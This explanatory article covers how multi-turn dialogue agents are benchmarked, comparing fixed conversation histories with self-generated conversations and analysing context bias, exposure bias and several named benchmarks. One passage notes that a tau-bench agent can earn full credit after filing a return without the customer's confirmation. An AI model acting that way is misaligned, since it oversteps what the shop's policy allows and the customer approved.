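# Evaluating multi-turn dialogue agents: fixed conversation histories and self-generated conversations

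## In what ways can an agent be tested over several turns?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a chat assistant or customer-service bot. Most now run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Comparison is easy when each task is a single question, because every agent can get the same one. Conversations are harder because, by the third or fourth message, much of the text an agent must respond to is from its own side of the conversation, and the test designer must decide where that text comes from. The designer can prepare the conversation so far and give every agent the same text to continue, or let each agent converse from the start, in which case no two agents will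 face quite the same conversation.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a retail task in which a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. A good conversation might begin with Davis asking for both in one message. The agent then looks up the order, explains the rule, and reports that the return would save 54.04 dollars and the exchange 41.64. Davis wants whichever saves more and picks the return, which the agent files and confirms.

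Each of those messages is a turn, so the conversation has four. A user turn and its reply form an exchange. The agent is the system under test, which writes the shop's side. The history of a reply is every turn before it. When the agent files the return, for example, the history contains Davis's request, the agent's explanation and Davis's choice. The agent also makes tool calls, which are structured requests that read or change the shop's database, and the customer never sees these. The trajectory is the complete sequence of turns, tool calls and results. Mei Davis is fictional. Yao and colleagues gave a language model a written brief (Davis is in debt, sad and "very brief") and had it write the customer's messages. A program that plays the user in this way is called a user simulator.

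### The same task under four designs

In a fixed-history evaluation of this conversation, the designer writes the first three turns, including the agent's explanation, and stops after Davis's choice. Every agent receives these turns and produces the fourth, which ends the conversation. The score depends only on whether that reply files the return of the bottle and nothing else. An agent that would have got the savings wrong or filed the exchange without asking has no chance to make those mistakes, because the prepared history already contains the correct explanation.

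In scripted-user evaluation, the designer prepares only Davis's two messages, and the agent writes both replies. The agent can now get the savings wrong. It can also do something sensible that the designer did not foresee, such as asking for a postcode to confirm Davis's identity before looking anything up. Davis's second message is sent anyway, and in it Davis chooses between two options that the agent has not offered. The designer may score either reply or both.

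Interactive evaluation replaces the script with a simulator or a person who responds to what the agent writes. The designer gives the simulator a brief, and the simulator writes each message after the agent's latest reply, so if the agent asks for a postcode, the simulator provides one. Yao and colleagues then score the outcome of the conversation. A run earns 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain both savings figures, and 0 otherwise. They concede that meeting these criteria is more a necessary condition for success than a sufficient one, because an agent can earn the 1 after filing the return without Davis's confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids. When a person replaces the simulator, a volunteer or paid worker plays Davis or brings their own errand, and usually rates the agent afterwards.

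| Design | Who writes the user turns | Who writes the earlier assistant turns | What the test usually scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history | People or a model, before the test | People or another model, before the test | One reply |
| Scripted-user | The designer, before the test | The tested agent | Each reply, or the last |
| Interactive, with a simulator | A program that responds to the agent | The tested agent | The outcome or the whole conversation |
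| Interactive, with people | A person who responds to the agent | The tested agent | A person's rating or preference |

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn conversation, gives notation for distinguishing these tests precisely. The user's turn in exchange $t$ is $q_t$, and the agent's reply is $r_t$. The history before that reply is $h_t = (q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_t)$, and the agent is a probability distribution over replies, $\pi(r_t \mid h_t)$. The survey defines a static test as a list of pairs $(h_t, y_t)$, each a finished history with a target reply. In an interactive test, the next user turn depends on what the agent just wrote: $q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$. A test with a scripted user fits neither definition. The user's next turn $q_{t+1}$ is the same whatever $r_t$ was, but $r_t$ still enters $h_{t+1}$, so the agent's next reply depends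 on its last one.

This middle case causes most of the confusion over the word "static", which researchers apply to both of the first two designs. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) uses it for tests in which the system produces only the last utterance after a sampled human conversation. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a study of systems that find insights in data tables, uses it for any test that fixes the user's inputs in advance, including a sequence of several inputs. A fixed history leaves out the agent's own earlier mistakes and makes it continue from words it might never have written. With a scripted user, the agent's mistakes remain in the conversation, but the user's later messages don't respond to them.

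Some recent papers distinguish tests on static logs from tests with a fixed sequence of user queries. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws the distinction in these terms. *TurnFlow* (2026) lists "static transcripts" and "predetermined user trajectories" separately and criticizes both for leaving out users who react.

### Where the well-known benchmarks fall

MT-Bench is a scripted-user test, although surveys often classify it differently. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 pairs of questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing and maths. One pair begins with a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii and continues: "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." This instruction only makes sense if the agent wrote the previous response. A language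 model grades each reply out of ten, and the benchmark score is the average of all 160 grades. Li and colleagues place the "MT-Bench family" largely among static tests, which they define as having a transcript or next-turn target fixed in advance. MT-Bench has no such transcript, because the agent writes its half of the conversation during the test.

Unlike MT-Bench, MT-Bench-101 tests agents on fixed conversation histories. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 generate whole dialogues and kept those that five human annotators all judged to be of high quality. The tested agent always continues from this "golden context", never from its own earlier replies. Bai, Liu and colleagues argue that this is fairer, because every agent responds to the same history, and that it makes the dialogues more coherent. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compare earlier benchmarks by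 whether they use live interaction "instead of pre-defined questions", and they list both MT-Bench and MT-Bench-101 as not doing so. Neither is interactive, but "pre-defined questions" fully describes only MT-Bench, since MT-Bench-101 also defines the earlier answers in advance. A poor second reply on MT-Bench may therefore result from a poor first reply, which cannot happen on MT-Bench-101.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is also a fixed-history test, and a purer one. It supplies 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending on a user turn, and scores only the agent's reply to that last turn, using a yes-or-no question written for the item. The team built the conversations before the test with the help of a simulated user. One language model played a user trying to provoke mistakes, another, drawn at random from a pool of six, replied, and human annotators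 then reviewed and edited the results. The team kept an item only if at least three of the six models failed it. The agent being tested receives the finished conversation and does not interact with the simulated user.

One of the benchmark's four categories, with 50 of the 273 items, is what Sirdeshmukh and colleagues call self-coherence. It tests whether an agent sticks to what it said earlier when the user contradicts it. In one item, the assistant has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to wifi, and the user later suggests that the only thing left is to choose a book. Oddly, the tested agent did not write that explanation, so the item measures coherence with an assistant turn that the agent finds in its history, which may or may not be the same as coherence with its own statements.

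τ-bench, the source of the Mei Davis task, is interactive, with a simulator and a score for the outcome. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *T1-Bench* (2026) follows the same pattern for agents that search, book, modify and cancel across several service domains: one model plays the customer from a set of goals, and the tested agent works with executable tools over fixed data.

The best-known interactive evaluation with people is Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as MT-Bench. A visitor sends the same messages to two anonymous models and votes for the one they prefer. The platform collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. Sending the same messages to both models limits the interaction, because from the second message on, the visitor has to write something that suits both replies.

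Some tests use a scripted user but let the length of the conversation depend on the agent. In EvolIF, a benchmark by Jia and colleagues, a random process generates user messages that switch topics, return to old ones, and add or remove constraints such as a required format. The agent's replies don't affect the content of these messages, so the user is still scripted in the terms used here. The test ends after a run of consecutive failures, three by default, which represents the user running out of patience. Jia and colleagues present this as an alternative to fixed scripts, but that is true only of the conversation's length.

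### Who wrote the history and what receives the score

With any of these designs, evaluators must also choose whether to score single replies or the conversation as a whole. Papers tend to conflate the two choices, as if a fixed history meant scoring one reply and an interactive test meant trajectory-level assessment, the scoring of a whole conversation or its outcome. These pairings are common but not necessary.

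MT-Bench-101 tests the agent at every turn of its 1,388 dialogues, always from the prepared history. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest grade becomes the score of the dialogue. Bai and colleagues reason that one failed reply can spoil a conversation whose parts are closely connected. That is a sound reason for taking the minimum, but the graded replies never formed a conversation, because each reply after the first follows prepared replies instead of the agent's own.

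In *ComperDial*, Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues (2024) separate turn-level from dialogue-level evaluation and divide the dialogue level into interactive and static evaluation. They chose static evaluation, taking 15 conversations between people and collecting a reply at each of seven turns from each of 97 dialogue agents and two human participants. Annotators scored all 10,395 replies and all 1,485 dialogues from 1 to 5.

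The two sets of human scores agree closely. Ranking the 99 systems by average turn score gives almost the same order as ranking them by dialogue score, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would be an identical order). For individual dialogues the correlation is 0.83. But no reply in this test could affect a later one, so there was less for a dialogue score to reflect beyond the quality of the separate turns. These data cannot show whether the two sets of scores would agree as well on conversations that the agents had conducted themselves.

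An evaluator can also do the opposite and let the agent write its own history, then score only one reply, as Zheng and colleagues do when they compare models on the second turn of MT-Bench alone. Readers therefore can't tell from a phrase like "dialogue-level score" in a results table where the history came from, and have to read the description of the test.

### Why the field began with fixed histories

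Dialogue researchers adopted fixed histories mostly because they were cheap and repeatable. A recorded human conversation supplies a history, and its next turn is a human reply to compare with the system's. Measures such as BLEU, which translation researchers developed to count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference, could then score any number of replies without anyone reading them. Finch and Choi examined 20 papers on open-ended chat systems, all from 2018 or later, and 14 of them used BLEU. Most human evaluations also used fixed histories. Judges read an excerpt that ended with the system's reply in 16 of the 20 papers, and they talked to the system in only two.

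Tests with people remain expensive. Dou and colleagues paid about 10,000 dollars for 909 conversations between 107 workers and nine models, covering maths tutoring and document writing. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average. The results are also hard to reproduce. In 34 cases two workers tackled the same maths problem with the same model, and in about a third of these only one worker reached the right answer.

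Finch and Choi (2020) objected to testing on fixed histories because an excerpt with a single system reply can hardly show whether a system's replies cohere with one another. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* that the test supplies the recorded history at every turn, regardless of what the system said, so an error in one turn is "buried" and doesn't affect the next. They wanted interactive tests with user simulators that write fluent natural language. Many simulators of the time exchanged structured codes with the system, but a complete agent needs to be tested on ordinary sentences. Researchers also questioned scoring against a reference reply, because most messages have many good answers and word overlap rewards resemblance to only one of them.

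Wakaki and colleagues argued in 2024 that interactive evaluation compares models under unequal conditions because each conversation depends on the worker who held it. They added that replacing the worker with a program does not help, since the histories still differ. This is true of any single pair of conversations, so designers of newer interactive tests have each agent hold many. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play fictional characters, every agent starts from the same ten opening scenes and talks to the same five user simulators twice in each. This gives each agent 100 conversations, none of which continues another agent's history, and makes the conditions comparable on average, though not turn by turn.

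## Why does a history the agent did not write distort its score?

A fixed history puts every agent in the same situation, but some agents might never have got into that situation themselves. In use, an agent continues a conversation that its own replies have shaped from the start. It may have made a mistake two turns ago, or asked for a detail that the benchmark's author didn't think of. Unless an agent replies equally well after a fixed history and after its own, its fixed-history score is off by some amount, called the context bias.

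### Context bias as a gap between two averages

Let $q(\pi, h)$ be the average quality of agent $\pi$'s reply after history $h$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It could be the probability that the reply is correct, for example. (This $q$ is a score, unlike the $q_t$ that stood for a user turn.) Now pick a turn, say the third. Whoever wrote the benchmark's assistant turns, call them source $b$, produces some third-turn histories more often than others, which gives a distribution $d_b(h)$. The tested agent, talking to the same users, produces its own distribution $d_\pi(h)$. Fixed-history evaluation estimates the average

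$$F(\pi) = \sum_h d_b(h)\, q(\pi, h),$$

while the agent's quality in use is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h d_\pi(h)\, q(\pi, h).$$

The agent and its replies are the same in both lines, and only the weights on the histories differ. The context bias is the difference:

$$\Delta(\pi) = F(\pi) - V(\pi) = \sum_h \big[d_b(h) - d_\pi(h)\big]\, q(\pi, h).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the test overstates the agent's performance. Both sides of the comparison need the same users because unrealistic users introduce a separate error, unrelated to who wrote the assistant turns.

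How large can $\Delta$ get? The standard measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h |d_b(h) - d_\pi(h)|$, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no history in common. Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from $q$ leaves $\Delta$ unchanged. Subtract one half. The quantity $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is never further than one half from zero, so

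$$|\Delta(\pi)| = \Big|\sum_h \big[d_b(h) - d_\pi(h)\big]\big(q(\pi,h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h |d_b(h) - d_\pi(h)| = \mathrm{TV}.$$

*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for training a student model on conversations that a teacher model recorded. For a loss that never exceeds $M$ in size, the bound is $2M$ times the distance, plus a term for the teacher's own unreliability.

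The distance starts at zero because the history before the first reply contains only the user's opening message. Each exchange introduces a factor that differs between agents, the probability of the reply, and the distance can never shrink because a longer history contains the shorter one. Liao and colleagues measured this drift along teacher-written histories. For each recorded action, they divided the student's probability by the teacher's, and the product of these ratios fell as the history grew. A recorded history is therefore less representative of the agent's own conversation at the tenth turn than at the second.

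The bound is nearly useless as a number for ordinary text. Two models hardly ever write the same paragraph word for word, so after one long reply the distance is close to 1, and the bound allows a gap of almost 100 points. The bound is more informative when only a few features of the history affect quality, such as whether an earlier reply contains an error, because then we only need to compare how often each source produces histories with those features.

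### Two agents that change places

Suppose two hypothetical agents, A and B, each have a three-turn conversation. After an error-free history, A errs 10% of the time and B 12%. After any earlier error, A errs 50% of the time and B 20%. A benchmark with error-free fixed histories therefore scores A higher at the third turn, with 90% of responses correct compared with 88% for B.

In self-generated conversations, A reaches the third turn with a clean history $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time. Its third-turn accuracy is then $0.81 \times 0.9 + 0.19 \times 0.5 = 82.4\%$. The same calculation for B gives $0.774 \times 0.88 + 0.226 \times 0.8 = 86.2\%$, almost four points higher.

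| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Third-turn accuracy, clean fixed history | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Third-turn accuracy, own history | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Context bias | +7.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Own third-turn histories that contain an error | 19.0% | 22.6% |
| Conversations with no error at all | 72.9% | 68.1% |
| Average number of errors per conversation | 0.42 | 0.39 |

More of B's own histories contain an error than A's do, so they differ more from the benchmark's histories. B's score is still less biased, because an earlier error lowers B's accuracy by only 8 points, compared with 40 for A. The ranking changes because the two biases are so unequal. It would have stayed the same if both scores had been 5 points too high.

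A still completes more conversations without any error than B, 72.9% against 68.1%, so A is the better choice for a task that fails at the first mistake. B is better if an occasional wrong answer is acceptable. The two measures differ more over ten turns. B's tenth reply is right 83% of the time, compared with 65% for A, but A completes 35% of conversations without error, compared with 28% for B. Clean fixed histories are the right test for someone who wants flawless conversations, because the history at every turn of a flawless conversation is also free of errors.

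The benchmark's author can also change which agent wins by choosing a different source for the fixed histories. If a share $p$ of the histories contains an error, A scores $90 - 40p$ and B scores $88 - 8p$, so they tie at $p = 1/16$. B wins when more than about 6% of the source's histories contain an error, and below that, A does. *TurnFlow* similarly concludes from its experiments that reusing conversations makes an evaluation "source-model dependent".

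### Blame and credit for the wrong turn

The formula gives the size of the gap but doesn't show what goes wrong in a particular conversation. Four things can go wrong, and they don't all change the score in the same direction.

An agent can lose points for an error it inherited from the fixed history. For example, a user cooking for twelve asks how much rice to buy, given that a recipe for four takes 150 grams. The assistant in the history answers "400 grams", though the right figure is 450. The user then asks, "And for two dinners like that?" The tested agent correctly doubles 400 and answers "800 grams", but it loses the point because the answer key has 900. Perhaps a really good agent would have noticed the earlier mistake, so the lost point isn't entirely unfair. But the score doesn't distinguish between failing to catch someone else's arithmetic error and being bad at arithmetic.

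Now suppose the tested agent is the one that would have said 400 grams, and the fixed history has the correct 450. Asked about two dinners, the agent says "900 grams" and gets full marks, because the history has replaced its earlier error with the right answer. A real cook relying on this agent from the start would have heard 400, then 800, and run short of rice. A benchmark that scores every turn from a fixed history, as MT-Bench-101 does, would mark the first answer wrong but still give the agent credit for a second answer it would not have reached alone.

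A sound approach can also count as a failure because the recorded assistant has already taken a different one. Suppose a user asks, "Can you rename my holiday photos by date?" The recorded assistant writes a twenty-line script, and the user then asks, "Which line do I change so that it skips the PNG files?" The tested agent would have offered a one-line command instead. If it now offers that command, with the PNG files excluded, the user gets what they wanted, but a checker that looks for the edited line marks the reply wrong.

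*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem at the level of single words, in a training method that sometimes lets a model continue its own text but always takes the next target word from a recorded sentence. If the recorded sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again.

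Finally, a fixed-history test can fail to measure how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes. Suppose a patient asks to move a dental appointment to Friday, and two agents each move it to Thursday. In a live conversation, the patient would object, and one agent might apologize and rebook while the other might insist that the patient had asked for Thursday. The fixed-history test stops at the mistake and gives both agents zero. A designer can write an error into the history to see whether the agent corrects it, but correcting someone else's error may be easier or harder than correcting its own.

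A fixed history lowers an agent's score when it contains errors the agent would not have made, and raises it when it omits errors the agent would have made. These effects can cancel in a benchmark's average, so an average close to the true value is weak evidence that the individual scores are right.

### Why earlier replies affect later ones

This matters because a language model writes each reply by continuing the text so far, which includes its past replies. Users often want the model to use those replies, since a request to "make the second one shorter" makes no sense without them. But errors and habits carry over in the same way.

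An error in the history can carry over directly, as the 400 grams of rice did, and it can also make new errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two effects with a simple task. The model has a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each user turn names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The researchers filled the earlier assistant turns with their own totals, making a chosen share of them wrong. They then counted the hundredth turn as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error could not by itself make the turn count as wrong.

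Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce likely continuations, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models were no less susceptible. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but got worse once it contained errors. These models resemble agent A in the example.

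Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by trial and error may have taught these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, and that it also helps that the models no longer see their old reasoning in later turns. So the effect is not inevitable in language models, and a benchmark that compares reasoning models with others on error-free histories may not show one of the main differences between them. The addition task is very artificial, but the researchers also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests of web shopping and household tasks.

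A model can also copy earlier replies that contain no outright error. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. An agent's past turns look like such examples, whether or not they are worth following. The paper examines attention weights, which determine how strongly each new word draws on each earlier one, and finds that each word in a reply draws heavily on words at a similar position in previous replies. As a conversation grew, the share of attention on past replies rose while the share on user messages stayed about level.

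A few turns that an agent did not write can affect its behaviour long after they leave its context, as Wan and colleagues found in a maze experiment. The model always started at the same position with the same goal, but after one of two prepared histories of four moves. The moves either headed efficiently towards the current position (left, left, up, up) or went back and forth (right, left, right, left). Over 64 episodes of up to 60 steps, the model did much worse after the back-and-forth history, even when it saw only its latest six exchanges. In that case the four prepared moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the model had continued the pattern with its own moves, and it scored 3.1. When the researchers instead cut the history back to one exchange each time it reached twelve, the score after the same bad start was 32.8.

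The same study compared full histories with the latest six exchanges across eight tasks, including games, web shopping and a simulated household. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off averaged 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with the shorter one. Llama 3.1-8B improved from 48.3 to 58.6. GPT-4o-mini improved only from 64.6 to 66.0, and it did better with the full history in the household and shopping tasks. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the maze results, because shortening the history also removes what the agent has learned about its surroundings.

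Wan and colleagues also do not claim to have proved that the attention pattern causes the poor results. They did train models to prefer the actions those models choose when given a shorter history, which reduced the pattern by more than 10%. With the history regularly cleared, Qwen3-8B's average then rose from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama's rose only from 59.2 to 59.8.

### How much ordinary conversations depend on earlier replies

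Mazes and running totals are extreme cases, since every turn builds on the one before. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked at 350 real conversations between people and chat assistants, each with five to ten exchanges. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the user's messages from the second onwards. They did so with five versions of the history:

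- the full history
- all user messages, with each past reply cut to a one-sentence summary
- only the latest exchange
- all user messages, with a placeholder for each past reply
- nothing before the current message

GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one the same model had written from the full history. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

Much of the history was unnecessary. Three of the four models wrote replies about as good as those from the full history when given summaries or only the latest exchange. Only one model did so with placeholders, and none did with no history. Summaries sometimes improved the replies. In one conversation about training neural networks, the model with the full history spent most of its reply answering the user's previous question again, while the model with summaries answered the new one.

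A fixed history sometimes does little harm, mainly because people often change the subject or ask things that stand alone. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as self-contained requests, such as "How do you call a function inside a function in Python?" In a separate count, 40% of messages referred back no further than the previous exchange. For a self-contained message, the agent's score $q(\pi, h)$ should barely depend on who wrote the earlier replies. The bias in a benchmark's average depends on its mix of messages. MultiChallenge's self-coherence items, for example, are far from self-contained because they are about what the assistant said earlier.

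Models sometimes draw on their old replies when they have no reason to, which Huang and colleagues call context pollution. In one case, a user had received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and later asked the model to use a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote correct code when its UMAP reply was left out of the context, but with that reply included, it carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new code and introduced a bug. Using another model as a classifier, the researchers found pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%) and in 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, the model stuck to an earlier task or assumption despite a new instruction.

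To test whether the length of the history alone was the cause, the researchers regenerated 96 of the polluted replies after replacing all earlier assistant turns with irrelevant text of the same length. None of the new replies showed pollution. This rules out length, but a perfect result was to be expected, since a model can hardly carry over an earlier mistake that is no longer there. A test on 103 school maths problems, whose details the user reveals bit by bit, is more convincing. The researchers could check the answers against a key, and accuracy partly recovered when they removed the model's past replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) similarly replays finished conversations with altered assistant turns to see whether the outcome changes.

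Huang and colleagues tested whether models benefit from seeing their own past replies, but their main experiment used a fixed history, with replies from the original chats rather than from the tested models. They noticed this and ran a second version in which each model's own replies went into the history. For two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, they report that keeping past replies beat omitting them when the replies came from the original chats, but that omitting them was better when the model had written them. Some of these differences are close to ties, so they don't establish much about the two models, but they do show how a conclusion can depend on who wrote the history. Even the second version was not a full conversation, because the user's messages still responded to the original assistant.

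### The same mismatch in training

Researchers studied this problem in training long before they considered it in testing chat assistants. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used steering in a racing game as one of their test cases. A good driver stays on the track, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back onto it. Once the learner drifts off, it faces situations it never saw in training, so it is likely to make another mistake.

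The standard result is that a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps in its own. The term is squared because the learner can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps after it. Ross and colleagues cite a worst-case example in which each output builds on the previous one. By their formula, a 1% error rate on correct histories leads to about 29 errors in 100 steps, compared with one if errors were independent. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's "inability to get back on track" after a mistake.

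The effect of a mistake therefore depends largely on how easily it can be repaired. Ross and colleagues prove that if a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the expert's cost of finishing the task, a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions produce has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$. When an expert could repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and errors add up without compounding. Conversations vary greatly in how easily mistakes can be repaired. A user can correct a wrong date in one message, but may never find out about a wrong dose. In Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations that result, and the learner trains on the answers. Interactive evaluation likewise tests an agent in situations that its own actions produce.

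*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) later showed that the worst case depends partly on the training loss. Its guarantees do not worsen with the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss, as is usual for language models, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Human writers are not that predictable, so the result applies only partly to conversation.

Ranzato and colleagues brought the problem into text generation and named it exposure bias. A language model learns to predict each word from the correct words before it, but when it generates text, it has to predict from words it wrote itself. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied the imitation-learning bounds to this case and tested them on a small version of GPT-2. As the model continued Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), its accumulated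 error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. It accumulated 61% more error than its accuracy on human text implied when it always picked the most likely next word, and 39% more when it sampled words according to their probabilities.

Arora and colleagues also explain why this does not show up in perplexity, the usual measure of a language model. Perplexity scores each predicted word after a passage of correct human text, just as a fixed-history evaluation scores each turn after a history the agent did not write, so the model's own earlier mistakes do not affect the score.

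*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found much less evidence that errors accumulate. The researchers had a model continue either real text or text it had generated itself. If errors accumulate, the continuation of real text should be clearly better, and the gap should grow with longer passages. The difference was under 1% by standard quality measures, with no clear growth. The model produced reasonable sentences even after the researchers shuffled the words of the real text, which they call self-recovery. The two findings can be reconciled because He and colleagues mostly measured whether the next few words were good text in general, while Arora and colleagues measured how far the model had strayed from what a better model would have written after the same words. A model can write fluent sentences that build on an earlier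 false statement.

Exposure bias and context bias are the same mismatch at different stages. Exposure bias harms the agent's performance, because it trained on histories written by others and must then continue its own. When an evaluator tests the agent on such histories, the mismatch is called context bias, and it distorts the score because the agent will continue its own conversations with users. Fixing one bias does not fix the other. Developers can now use reinforcement learning to train an agent on its own conversations, which, as Liao and colleagues point out, teaches it to recover from its own mistakes rather than those from another source. Such an agent may do better with users than a fixed-history test suggests, because the test requires it to continue from turns unlike those it learned to handle.

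## How large is the distortion, and does it change which agent ranks higher?

Few studies measure context bias directly by scoring the same agents both on fixed histories and in their own conversations. More often, researchers compare fixed histories of different quality, or give one model another model's conversation, and measure how much the score changes.

### The same story in better and worse prose

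*Beyond Borrowed Histories*, which introduces the role-play benchmark PALATE, reports an experiment that varies only the quality of the writing. The researchers took five real conversations between a user and an agent playing a character, each more than 20 exchanges long. They kept every user message and plot event, and produced two new versions of the character's turns. One was specific, natural and responsive to what the user did, while the other told the same events in generic, repetitive prose. Neither version could add or drop facts or contradict the story, so an inherited factual error should not explain any difference in score.

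Four agents then wrote a reply at 20 points in each conversation, once after each version. This produced 100 replies per agent for each version, or 800 in total. None of these replies became part of a later history. A language model graded each reply from 1 to 5.

| Agent | After good prose | After poor prose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
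| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| All four | 4.64 | 4.30 | 0.33 |

The average score gap between good-prose and poor-prose histories is a third of a point, but it varies a lot between agents. GPT-5.1 wrote almost equally well after either, while DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote worse after poor prose. GPT-5.1's lead over DeepSeek therefore more than doubles, from 0.37 points after good prose to 0.84 after poor prose.

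The ranking hardly changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.07 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro after good prose and 0.01 behind after poor prose. The 0.01 gap is too small to separate them because the 100 replies come from only five conversations.

The paper also reports that, relative to the original conversations, good histories raised scores by 0.21 and poor ones lowered them by 0.13. These figures are less reliable than the gap between the two versions because the researchers never ran the four agents on the original histories. They compared all four with the same 100 replies, which averaged 4.43, so the differences also depend on who wrote those replies. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above this baseline even with poor histories, more likely because it writes better replies than the baseline's author than because the poor histories helped.

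The judge read the history along with each reply, so the agents may instead have written equally well both times while the judge reacted to the surrounding text. To test this, the researchers kept the replies and swapped the histories that the judge saw.

| History shown to the judge | Replies written after poor prose | Replies written after good prose |
|---|---|---|
| Good prose | 3.85 | 4.64 |
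| Poor prose | 4.30 | 4.50 |

Replies written after good prose scored 0.79 higher than those written after poor prose when the judge saw the good history, and 0.20 higher when it saw the poor one. The average, which the paper gives as 0.49, is the effect of the history on what the agent writes. The effect on the judge is the change in the same replies' scores when it saw the good history instead of the poor one. Replies written after poor prose lost 0.45 and those written after good prose gained 0.14, an average of −0.16. The two effects add up to the original gap of 0.33. If anything, the judge was harder on replies shown after good prose, so leniency toward them does not explain the gap.

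Inherited prose changes what agents write, and the average effect was positive for all four. The size of the effect is less certain. It could be 0.79 or 0.20, depending on which history the judge reads. The researchers attribute the low score of 3.85 to a contrast effect, in which a flat reply looks worse after lively prose. But both sets of replies scored best when judged with the history they were written for, so replies paired with the other history may also have lost points for an abrupt change of style.

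This experiment compares two kinds of fixed history and has no matching test in which the agents build their own. PALATE's main results allow a rough comparison because they use the same grading scale but come from free conversations with simulated users. In those conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.50 to 4.34), whereas it scored lower than Gemini after both kinds of fixed history. The characters and users also differed, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking depends on whether the history is fixed or self-generated.

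### Similar averages, different verdicts

*TurnFlow* tests agents on both fixed and self-generated histories. In its scenarios, a user's requirements build up over several turns until a final request tests whether the agent has kept track of them. One scenario starts with a bakery owner who has two part-time employees and wants to work with a nearby coffee shop. The owner then adds daily deliveries at 6 am, a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the agent has to point out that the bakery can't do all this.

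The researchers ran 200 matched cases, from an earlier version of the benchmark, in four ways:

| Test | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Final reply only, after a fixed history | 32.5% |
| Replay of user messages from an earlier conversation | 35.0% |
| Simulated user who responds to the agent | 36.5% |
| User messages filled in from templates | 43.5% |

The templates gave the highest score because they state every requirement plainly, while a simulated user may paraphrase a requirement or leave it out. That seven-point gap therefore comes from the user's side and has little to do with who wrote the assistant turns. The gap between the fixed history and the responsive user is four points, or eight cases out of 200. A pass rate from 200 cases has a standard error of more than three points, so on its own this gap could easily be chance.

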